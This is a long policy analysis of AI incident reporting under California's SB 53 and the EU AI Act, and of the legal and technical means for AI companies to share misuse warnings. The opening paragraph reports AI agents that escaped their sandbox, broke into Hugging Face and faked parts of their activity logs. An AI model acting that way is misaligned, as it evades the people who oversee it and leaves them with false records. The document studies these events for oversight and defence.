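According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the sort of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems closer to the text, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive it. When they wrote in July, it was also unclear whether the agents had hidden anything. The research group METR later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue. Catastrophic risk is now the hardest condition to satisfy, because the damage the agents did was limited and far short of mass casualties.

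Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the law requires a developer to settle these questions before it reports, when a report is meant to help settle them. They want states to collect information before anyone gets hurt and to cover models that companies use only internally. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

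### Europe's wider but vaguer duty

The EU's duty to report incidents looks broader. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that the duty applies to models on the market, while an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved. If the research model had been the only one involved, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the incident.

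OpenAI filed a report on the German wiki incident. The Commission would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether it arrived "without undue delay". It was also unclear which deadline in the code applied, since the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

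Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about their summer incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The power to ask follow-up questions may be more useful than the first report, which a company often has to write before it understands what happened.

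### What other industries have learned

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes any reporting system by seven choices. The table applies these to California's law and to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), aviation's best-known voluntary system.

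| Choice | California's SB 53 | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: learning or accountability | Mainly accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers and the public, to the state | People who work in aviation, to NASA |
| Type of incident: safety, security or rights | Safety and some security | Safety |
| How far the danger has developed | Mostly actual harm | Includes near misses |
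| Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers | Voluntary |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | The state | NASA, which removes it from the report |
| What happens afterwards | The state may inform other officials | NASA publishes warnings about hazards |

Wei and Heim found that few incident reporting systems are good at both learning from incidents and holding people accountable, because people who fear a fine don't report. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) avoids this problem by sending reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975.

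Copying the design does not guarantee success. The US railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, given how fiercely they compete and how little they disclose about their models. Aviation's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in AI.

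Some evidence supports mandatory reporting. One study found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. But the wording of the laws mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there kept quiet even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole. SB 53's conditions about deception and catastrophic risk give a reluctant developer at least as much room to avoid reporting.

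### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, as when the maintainer refused the malicious code during AISI's tests. Near misses are valuable because they are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A reporting system that covers only serious harm therefore misses most of the incidents people could learn from.

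*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Most had caused no known real-world harm, and some came from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour.

The volume of reports should be manageable. ASRS has received two million since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year. AI incidents may also be easier to group. AISI's 19 actions could be grouped into a few connected behaviours, most of them from a single agent. A developer could report one pattern and the number of times it appeared, instead of filing thousands of nearly identical forms.

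### Whether broader duties would silence companies

The FMF argues that near misses should be reported voluntarily. It warns that broad reporting duties would make serious incidents harder to spot among trivial ones, and that short deadlines would produce unreliable reports. Its main worry is that companies would tell each other less about problems if doing so could trigger a duty to report them to a regulator.

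FMF members have an interest in keeping the duties narrow because they would have to file many of these reports. The worry is still reasonable, and Wei and Heim's findings on punishment support it. But airlines have long had to report certain accidents and collisions to the regulator, while ASRS has collected voluntary reports under separate protections. This suggests that the main threat to sharing is punishing people for what they volunteer, which a law can avoid while still requiring reports of serious events.

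The evidence against relying on companies' goodwill comes from 2026. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still decide how, when and what to report. OpenAI let outside investigators study only what the agents did between June 26 and July 13, although it had seen warning signs in May. The investigators also had to agree not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. OpenAI itself complained in September that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS.

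The two sides disagree less about deadlines. Wei and Heim suggest a short first notice for severe incidents, with details to follow once the company has investigated. Arnold and Llerena would accept periodic reports for less urgent events, with companies' names removed where appropriate. Either approach would address the FMF's complaint about rushed analysis.

The harder task is to write a trigger that is broad enough to catch near misses and precise enough for the FMF. A rule could require a report whenever a model gains internet access that its developer tried to deny it. Staff can usually establish this from network logs without deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone. With California's 15-day deadline, the developer would have had to report the events of May 26 by June 10, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. The rule would have missed the false police tip, though,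 because Anthropic had deliberately given Claude access to live websites.

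## What law allows AI companies to share

When an AI company warns a competitor rather than a government, it must consider three bodies of law: antitrust, communications privacy and data protection. Suppose OpenAI bans a customer who used a jailbreak to write phishing software, and wants to warn Anthropic. In roughly increasing order of legal risk, it could describe the jailbreak, share the customer's IP address, name the customer, or send the text of the conversations.

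| What OpenAI shares | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a jailbreak, with no user data | Usually lawful | Usually lawful; data-protection law does not apply if nobody is identifiable |
| Network address | Usually lawful; the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects it if it helps identify a cyber threat | Often personal data; lawful if necessary for security and proportionate |
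| Customer's name or email address | Federal communications law allows it, but privacy promises, state law and defamation law may not | Harder to justify; a list of suspected offenders may need specific legal authority |
| Text of a conversation | May be illegal without consent or another exception | Very hard to justify in full, especially if it reveals health, politics or religion |

### Warning a competitor and agreeing with one

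The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most exchanges of information under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Sharing a list of hackers' network addresses does little harm to competition because the list doesn't reveal prices. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, took this view of sharing cybersecurity information in a 2014 statement. They contrasted technical threat data with information on prices, output or business plans, according to the Benton Institute's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement*.

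In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court considered something very like cross-provider misuse. Cement makers let contractors reserve cement for a particular building job at a fixed price, with no obligation to take it. Some contractors reserved the full amount from several makers at once, and each maker saw only one ordinary reservation. If the price rose, the contractors took the extra cement and used it elsewhere. The Court allowed the makers to compare contracts to catch this. It also let them exchange lists of customers who were behind on their bills, noting that each maker still decided for itself whom to give credit.

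An agreement about what to do with the information is riskier. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to refuse anyone whom two of them had banned, the customer could call it a group boycott. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), courts have mainly reserved automatic condemnation for boycotts by firms that have market power or control something a competitor needs. A joint refusal to serve a competitor such as DeepSeek over distillation therefore looks more like a classic boycott than a joint refusal to serve a phisher, even though distillation is where the companies have most wanted to cooperate. It is safer for OpenAI to send the facts and for Anthropic to investigate and decide alone.

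Lawyers at the AI companies seem to be more cautious than this. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) testified that antitrust worries had made members cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and that they had not discussed countering it at all. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes this testimony, calls antitrust a central reason that developers don't cooperate more. Its authors helped develop a bill on the subject, and companies may find antitrust a convenient excuse for keeping information from competitors. Still, in-house lawyers have reason to be cautious, because they get little credit for approving a harmless exchange, and approving an illegal one could cost the company triple damages.

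Current guidance doesn't help AI companies much. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, which they were still working on in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Their 2014 statement covers cybersecurity, so it supports sharing a hacker's IP address more clearly than sharing a biology jailbreak. It also doesn't change liability under privacy laws, according to Braverman's *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014).

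A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. In 2014 the department gave a favourable letter to CyberPoint, which wanted to run a platform for sharing data on cyberattacks. Just Security objects that such letters often take months. That is too slow for an urgent question about one jailbreak, but a single letter could approve a standing arrangement in advance. The letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

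### Why the text of a conversation is different

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that carry messages for the public, or store and process the public's data, from knowingly disclosing the contents to others. The Act does let them share names, addresses and other customer records with other companies, but they generally need a legal order or an exception to give those records to the government.

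Congress wrote the Act with email and rented computers in mind, so how it applies to chatbots is uncertain. If a user's message is addressed to OpenAI, then OpenAI is the recipient and may consent to disclosing it. If a hospital's software sends patient notes through an API, OpenAI looks more like a processor working for the hospital, which the Act does cover. But the Act protects data held by a processor only if the processor may not use it for anything beyond storage and processing. In 2024 a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could use their customers' messages for their own business, and the state's supreme court agreed to review the decision. Many AI providers similarly reserve the right to train on conversations.

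If the Act applies, a summary of the conversation would not solve the problem, because the Act's definition of contents includes information about what a message means. The company would need an exception:

- The user consented. A provider could write this into its terms, though a court might doubt that a clause nobody reads amounts to consent.
- Disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. This could cover distillation, where the provider is the victim, but hardly a fraud against strangers.
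- Someone is in danger of death or serious injury. This exception allows disclosure only to a government.

If a user appears to be planning a poisoning, a legal exception allows OpenAI to send the conversation to the police but not to warn Anthropic.

### The European tests

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, and it applies to American companies that offer services to people in the EU. Personal data often includes IP addresses. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that even an IP address that changes can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means of finding out who was using it.

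The most likely legal basis for sharing is legitimate interest, which has three requirements. The company, or whoever receives the data, must have a legitimate interest, and the GDPR's preamble lists preventing fraud and keeping networks secure as examples. Sharing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the person concerned must not outweigh it.

Most of the limits on sharing come from the necessity test. If Anthropic can find the phisher's account from a network address, it doesn't need the name. The same test weighs against pooling everyone's suspicion scores. In the earlier illustration, sharing scores only for people who had already looked somewhat suspicious to one provider caught nearly as many misusers as full pooling, and it avoided sharing data on more than nine million people. When a less intrusive method works almost as well, a company would struggle to show that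 it needed the more intrusive one. Even the narrower method shared data on about 880,000 innocent people, so it could easily fail the balancing test.

Many conversations with AI systems mention illnesses or political views. The GDPR gives such data extra protection, so companies need more than a legitimate interest to share it. They may share data about criminal offences only under official control or where a law specifically authorises it, and this rule could cover a shared list of suspected fraudsters.

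### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Companies had similar fears about sharing information on hackers, so in 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the government for cybersecurity purposes, regardless of other US laws, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Act doesn't permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists, and it doesn't require anyone to share.

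AI misuse meets the definition of a threat only if it is an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security of an information system or the data on it.

- The extortionist who stole keys to several companies' models clearly fits.
- A customer who uses Claude to attack a bank's network fits too, because the bank's system is in danger.
- A jailbreak that produces malware is arguable. It defeats a safeguard, but the computer running the model is unharmed.
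- A biology jailbreak is harder to fit, and the fake dating apps harder still.

Distillation poses another problem because the Act excludes actions that solely violate a consumer service's terms. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described involved more than that, but a customer who pays under a real name and trains a model on the answers may have violated only the terms. Just Security concludes that the Act does not cover the current AI risks. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share such data, is more optimistic. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what is needed for AI, but that Congress should add things like distillation. His reading seems right for hacking but too generous for most other misuse.

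The Act has also become an unreliable basis for sharing. Its original term ended on September 30, 2025, and it lapsed during the government shutdown that followed. In November, Congress revived it until January 30, 2026. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports a second lapse, presumably after that date. A further extension lasted until the end of September, and a stopgap funding bill then moved the deadline to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but due to expire within days. If it lapses again, information that companies have already shared under it will stay protected, but anything they share after the lapse will not be.

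The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked any long extension that doesn't come with limits on government pressure over online speech. Daniel hasn't seen much change in sharing so far, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations, which would include AI companies, from starting to share.

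### The 2026 bill for AI companies

On July 23, 2026, a Democrat and a Republican from each chamber of Congress introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information or help one another against listed AI risks. These include distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security, and AI that helps someone make a biological or cyber weapon. A company sued under antitrust law would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address such a risk. Price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office.

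An earlier version, Latta's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, suggests what the protection might mean in practice. It defined "exclusively" to allow an insubstantial amount of other use. It also did not exclude exchanges of customer lists from protection, as the 2015 Act explicitly does, which would make it easier for OpenAI to tell Anthropic which customers it suspects.

But the exemption in that text covers only antitrust law. It would not let OpenAI send Anthropic a conversation that the Stored Communications Act protects, and no American statute can excuse a breach of the GDPR. The list of risks would also exclude ordinary fraud and most influence operations.

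The bill has a political problem because it would also let companies agree to delay or limit new models if they first notified the Justice Department. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. The Chamber had asked them about slowing the rollout of new capabilities, not about warnings of misuse. A bill limited to information sharing would avoid most of these objections.

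Senators had also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists only one action on the separate bill, its introduction in the Senate.

### How banks share suspicions about customers

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 is a closer model for warnings about named customers. It lets banks and other financial institutions exchange information about people and companies they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. For example, if a customer of Bank A makes a series of cash deposits just under $10,000, the level above which banks must report them, and wires the money to an account at Bank B, the two banks could share what they know about the customer.

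1. Both banks must have registered with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. Each names a contact person and renews its registration every year.
2. Bank A checks that Bank B is on FinCEN's list of participants, then asks who owns the account and where the money went next.
3. Bank B may answer or decline. If it answers, it can include names and transactions, but not whether it has filed a suspicious activity report, the confidential notice that banks send to FinCEN.
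4. Bank A may use the answer to identify and report laundering, to comply with the laundering rules, or to decide whether to keep the account or allow a transaction. It must keep the information secure and confidential.

A bank that follows these rules is not liable under any federal or state law or any contract for sharing the information or for not telling the customer. This protection is far broader than the one in the AI bill. A similar rule for AI could let registered providers exchange the names of suspected fraudsters without first working out which of several laws might apply.

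Registration figures would be weak evidence of how much banks use the system, because a registered bank can ignore every request and doesn't have to report how many it sends. Legal doubts seem to have persisted despite the safe harbour. In December 2020, 19 years after the law passed, FinCEN issued new guidance explaining, among other things, that a bank can share information without first tracing money to a particular crime. A safe harbour for AI would probably need similar guidance sooner, because "misuse" is vaguer than "money laundering".

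Banks also differ from AI companies in that the law requires them to verify their customers' identities and run anti-money-laundering programmes, and government examiners check that they do. An AI provider may know only a customer's email address, so a name it shares is more likely to belong to the wrong person.

### The customer who did nothing wrong

If a thief used a freelance programmer's API key for phishing, OpenAI might ban the account and give the programmer's email address to Anthropic, which might then ban the programmer too.

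No general federal law requires either company to tell a programmer in Texas about the warning or correct it. The programmer can appeal to each company separately, but if OpenAI restores the account, it doesn't have to tell Anthropic. The programmer could in principle sue for defamation, though courts usually protect a warning given in good faith to someone with a shared interest in it. Californians have somewhat stronger rights because state law lets them ask large companies to disclose and correct their personal data, with some exceptions for security.

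In Germany, the programmer would have much stronger legal rights. Anthropic would normally have to tell them within a month that it had received their data, and from whom, unless this would seriously undermine the purpose of sharing it. The programmer could demand a correction, which OpenAI would have to pass on to every company it had warned unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring firm SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can be such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. If Anthropic automatically banned everyone to whom OpenAI gave a high score, both companies could be responsible. It is less clear whether losing access to a chatbot is a significant enough effect, but it probably is for a programmer who earns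 a living with it.

American law also has a model for correcting mistakes. Some banks check applicants with agencies such as ChexSystems, which collect reports of mishandled accounts. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bank that turns someone down because of such a report must say which agency supplied it. The applicant can get a copy and dispute it, and the agency generally has 30 days to investigate. Customers have no comparable rights under Section 314(b), because telling a money launderer about an inquiry could ruin it. AI companies could delay notice during an investigation for the same reason, but that doesn't justify keeping a mistake secret after the investigation ends.

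### The civil-liberties objection

Civil libertarians can object that if AI companies exchange suspicions about their users, the result is a private blacklist, with no judge and no right to a hearing. The information may also be sensitive, since people tell chatbots things they would not put in an email. The Constitution limits searches by the government but not by companies, so companies could collect and compare material that the police would need a warrant to demand, then voluntarily give some of it to the government. The 2015 Act adds to this concern because it lets agencies use what they receive to investigate certain other crimes, including identity theft and espionage.

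Sharing tips also poses a danger to political speech. Paul's amendment concerns social media, but AI companies have exchanged tips about political posts in several cases. OpenAI's tip about a Kenyan user helped expose someone praising a minister under false identities. A tip about a sincere campaigner who posts a lot could look much the same. The 2015 Act's definition of a threat excludes actions protected by the First Amendment, but the Act doesn't stop companies from sharing tips about those actions without its protection.

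Defenders of sharing reply that each company already watches its own service for abuse, and that a narrow warning reveals little more. A jailbreak or the address of a hacker's server contains no information about anyone's illness or politics. They add that doing nothing also harms people, such as those deceived by the fake dating apps. This argument is convincing for technical indicators, but much less so for names and conversations. The duty to remove personal information helps, but the 2015 Act applies it only to information the company knows is personal and unrelated to the threat, so a company that checks less carefully is required to remove less.

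## What AI and cloud providers could match

The data that companies can share with the least legal risk is often the easiest for an actor to replace. An actor can change a network address in minutes but may keep using the same real name or bank card for years, and those reveal far more about a person. A warning helps only if the recipient has the same item in its records and the actor is still using it.

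### What each company has on file

A developer holds prompts, answers, account details and flags from its automated filters, but it doesn't keep all of them. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts after the model answers. According to Anthropic, the platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude used a service with zero data retention to hide what they asked. After the ban, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with the same arrangement.

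A reseller has sign-up and payment details for people whom the developer sees only as one large account. An honest reseller could check a warning against its customer list, but a dishonest one would be no help. Anthropic says that MiniMax ran a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect customers' exchanges with American models as training data.

A cloud host has bills, records of computing use and a list of who rented each of its network addresses. The list may be the most useful to an AI developer, which can see the address a request came from. If that address belongs to a rented server, the host can look up who was paying for it at the time. A bird flu researcher outside the US reached Claude through rented American servers. The studio behind the fake dating apps ran part of its system on Google Cloud, and one French-speaking criminal used ten rented Amazon machines to search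 1.8 million Android apps for exposed passwords and keys. In each case a hosting company had a record of the customer, though perhaps under a false name.

Payments are probably more useful for identifying a cloud host's customers than a chat service's, because renting hundreds of chips costs more than most disposable cards will cover. Computing use is a poor identifier, because a fraudster's use looks much like a start-up's.

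The lifetimes in this table are rough estimates, based partly on how actors in Anthropic's cases behaved.

| Item | Who holds it | Does it identify the same actor elsewhere? | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Developer, or a host that runs the model | Only if the actor reuses distinctive wording | Until the actor rewords it |
| Safety flag | Developer | No, it describes behaviour | Weeks, as background |
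| Email address | Developer, reseller, host | Yes, if the actor reuses it | Days if disposable, years if real |
| Payment card | Whoever bills the customer | Yes, unless it is virtual or stolen | From one purchase to several years |
| Network address | All three | Partly, since strangers may share it | Hours for a borrowed home connection, weeks for a rented server |
| Web domain or app name | Host, or a developer that sees it in prompts | Usually | Months |
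| Computing use | Host | No | As long as the project lasts |

Experienced actors plan for bans. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable emails, virtual cards and residential proxies, which pass traffic through ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned the pool, Alibaba quickly moved to a second one. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it whenever they did, so a warning that listed the malware's files might be useless within hours.

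Providers therefore have to share warnings quickly. If an actor abandons half of its addresses every week, only about 6% of the addresses on a list will still be in use after four weeks. An actor's habits can last longer than its addresses. Alibaba added the same prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and another provider could have searched for that prompt regardless of which account it came from.

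### Formats that already exist

Security companies exchange this kind of data in a language called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). A companion protocol, TAXII, lets one organisation's server pass STIX records to another's.

A STIX record is text with named fields that software can read. *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), a draft update from OASIS, the standards body that maintains STIX, gives each record a permanent number and a creation time. The sender can add a confidence level from 0 to 100 and markings that say how recipients may handle the record. Only the record's creator may revise or revoke it. *STIX 2.1 Indicator SDO*, documentation from the software maker EclecticIQ, shows that an indicator can also have start and end dates.

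STIX has ready-made types for network addresses, domains, email addresses and files, but not for prompts. Companies can add their own types, though the security firm dogesec notes little standardisation in how they share prompt-based indicators. A pattern that matches one sentence will miss the same request in different words, so dogesec favours rules that can also use a language model to classify a prompt's intent. Such rules should catch more, but two companies' models may classify the same prompt differently.

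Investigators often describe behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives each attacker technique a code, such as T1566 for phishing. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, applied the catalogue to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They summarised what each account did, picked out the techniques and matched them to codes, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

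Another company can use the codes to work out what to look for, but most of them don't identify anyone. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware, which all falls under a single code. The code for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a victim's network, narrows the search much more because only 54 accounts used Claude for that.

ATT&CK also has gaps. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, Claude chained many stages of an attack with little human direction. The campaign used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used, and the catalogue has no code for the chaining that made the campaign dangerous. Since ATT&CK is about cyberattacks, it isn't much use for describing romance fraud or virus research.

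Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It adds three parts:

- up to 35 points for threat, which covers the actor's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection;
- up to 35 for vulnerability, which covers how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the interface is;
- up to 30 for impact, actual or potential.

An account with 20, 25 and 10 points would score 55. The November campaign scored 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the rise.

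The score would be hard to compare between companies. Claude grades the actor's skill, and Anthropic's own filters supply part of the impact score, so a 60 at Anthropic need not mean the same as a 60 at OpenAI. Guru and colleagues found that leaving out skill barely changed the ranking, which suggests that Claude's skill grades matter little, but another company could still rank the accounts differently. The score measures how dangerous an account is, not how sure Anthropic is about who was using it.

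### A minimal shared record

Six fields would cover most of what a recipient needs. The values here are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Network address 203.0.113.25 |
| Behaviour | Phishing (T1566), aimed at bank customers |
| Confidence | 70 out of 100, from the sender's own logs |
| Time | December 2, 2026, 14:00 to 16:30 UTC |
| Permitted use | Search own logs and open an inquiry; no automatic ban, no passing on |
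| Expiry | December 9, 2026 |

Suppose OpenAI sends this record to Google, and Google finds three accounts that used the address during those two and a half hours. Two were used for homework. The third was used to request copies of a bank's login page, so Google's investigators examine that account. Without the behaviour field, they would have had to investigate all three. Without the time field, they might have had dozens to investigate, because the address could belong to someone else the next day. Times to the nearest minute are precise enough for this, whereas the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) needs milliseconds.

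If the companies wrote the record in the STIX format, it would also include the sender's name and a record number, which they would need to make corrections.

### Why hashing a phone number does not hide it

To use the record, OpenAI had to give Google an address that Google might never have seen. Companies may want to find out which phone numbers and email addresses they have in common without revealing the rest.

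The companies could try this by exchanging hashes, but hashing alone would not keep phone numbers secret. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, always the same string for the same input. Although nobody can practically calculate the input from the string, Google could hash every possible phone number and see which result matched the string from OpenAI. A North American number has ten digits, so there are at most 10 billion of them. A good graphics card can compute billions of common hashes a second, so the search would take seconds.

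Mixing a secret word into every number before hashing would stop outsiders from doing this, but not the two companies, because both need the word to produce matching hashes.

### Comparing lists without showing them

Private set intersection solves this by giving each firm a secret that the other never learns. In one simple version, the secret is an exponent, and each firm raises numbers to that power. In an example with small numbers, the firms do all arithmetic modulo 23, meaning they divide each result by 23 and keep only the remainder. A public rule turns each phone number into a starting number. Firms A and B have both banned a customer whose phone number maps to 4. A's secret exponent is 3, and B's is 5.

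1. A computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, and sends 18 to B.
2. B raises 18 to the fifth power, which leaves 3, and sends the 3 back.
3. B computes 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12, and sends 12 to A.
4. A computes 12³ = 1,728, which leaves 3.

The two results match because both firms have computed 4¹⁵, and the order in which they apply the exponents makes no difference. Suppose B has also banned someone A has never heard of, whose number maps to 9. B sends 8 for that person, and A turns it into 6. Nothing on A's list comes out as 6, so A learns that B has another entry but not whose it is.

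With numbers this small, A could find B's exponent by trying every possibility. Real systems use far larger numbers, often hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find the exponent on an ordinary computer. A also can't test every phone number on its own, because it needs B to apply B's exponent to each guess.

But A could submit a list of ten million guesses, so B has to limit how many entries it accepts from A. The method also reveals roughly how long each list is, and A learns from a match that B has banned that customer, which the customer might well want to keep private. It finds only exact matches, so a phone number with a missing digit goes unnoticed. It also provides no way to check whether anyone on either list did anything wrong.

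Private matching takes little time. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites two-party systems that compare sets of millions of items in under a second. The paper's own method supports more parties and protects against some of them cheating, provided that two designated parties don't collude. With about a million items per party, four parties took about 5 seconds, while fifteen took up to 13 seconds and exchanged as much as 1.9 gigabytes of data. Those times were measured on a laptop and leave out preparatory computation. Over a slower connection, one ten-party run took 66 seconds instead of 9.

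That method finds only items that every party holds, so it would miss a phisher whom only two of six providers had banned. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) describes a method that reveals items held by at least a chosen number of parties. This method took 45 seconds for ten parties with 65,536 items each and a threshold of five. Six providers could also compare their lists in pairs, which takes 15 comparisons.

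Ling and colleagues also describe a variant that reveals only how many items match. Providers could use that count to help estimate how common cross-provider misuse is, without identifying any customer.

### Lantern's signals about child abuse

Technology companies already share indicators on a large scale in two other fields. Lantern, a programme to fight online child sexual exploitation, began in 2023 and had 31 member companies by the end of 2025, including three financial institutions. A member that finds abuse on its service can upload a signal, such as a web address or an account detail, for the others to check.

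According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, members shared 983,602 signals that year:

| Type of signal | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 |
| Hashes of images and other files | 369,230 |
| Keywords and prompts for generative AI | 32,729 |
| Account information | 6,941 |

Account information made up less than 1% of the total, but it appears in several of the report's best cases. In one, Meta shared signals about a man who was distributing abuse images and arranging to meet children for money. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find a network of 18 accounts with suspected links to sales of such images. The Tech Coalition, which has an interest in showing that Lantern works, says the payments would have been hard to recognise without that context. Each payment probably looked ordinary on its own, like the losing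 half of a market manipulation.

Members reported acting against 31,504 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern's signals (another page of the report gives 31,485), as well as 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. These actions were in addition to any that the company sending the signal had already taken. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* lists 102,082 accounts and 135,077 web addresses for the year before. The number of accounts therefore fell by more than two-thirds while membership grew. Part of the fall may come from changes in how companies count, since reporting is voluntary. But the Tech Coalition also wants members to send more recent signals and several details about each offender, because some signals concern activity that recipients have already dealt with.

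Lantern depends heavily on people. Staff must review a signal before uploading it, and the recipient must investigate before acting on it. In 2025, only five companies had connected their software directly to the database, while 22 used it through a web page. AI companies could likewise find it easier to build a database than to get 31 companies to use it well.

### A database of terrorist material

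The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a database of hashes of terrorist images, videos and documents. It includes ordinary hashes, which find only exact copies, and perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone crops or compresses a picture. Members add labels, say whether they agree with each other's labels, and decide for themselves what to remove. They share no user data. GIFCT (2025) reported that the database held 408,000 distinct items in 2024, but this figure doesn't measure how much material the database helped remove.

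Anthropic was one of seven companies that joined GIFCT in 2025, according to the group's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Hashes suit material that people upload repeatedly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation, and 12,614 of them came from matching hashes. Hash matching would do little against a fraudster who asks Claude to write a new email every time.

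### Wrong matches, planted entries and missing context

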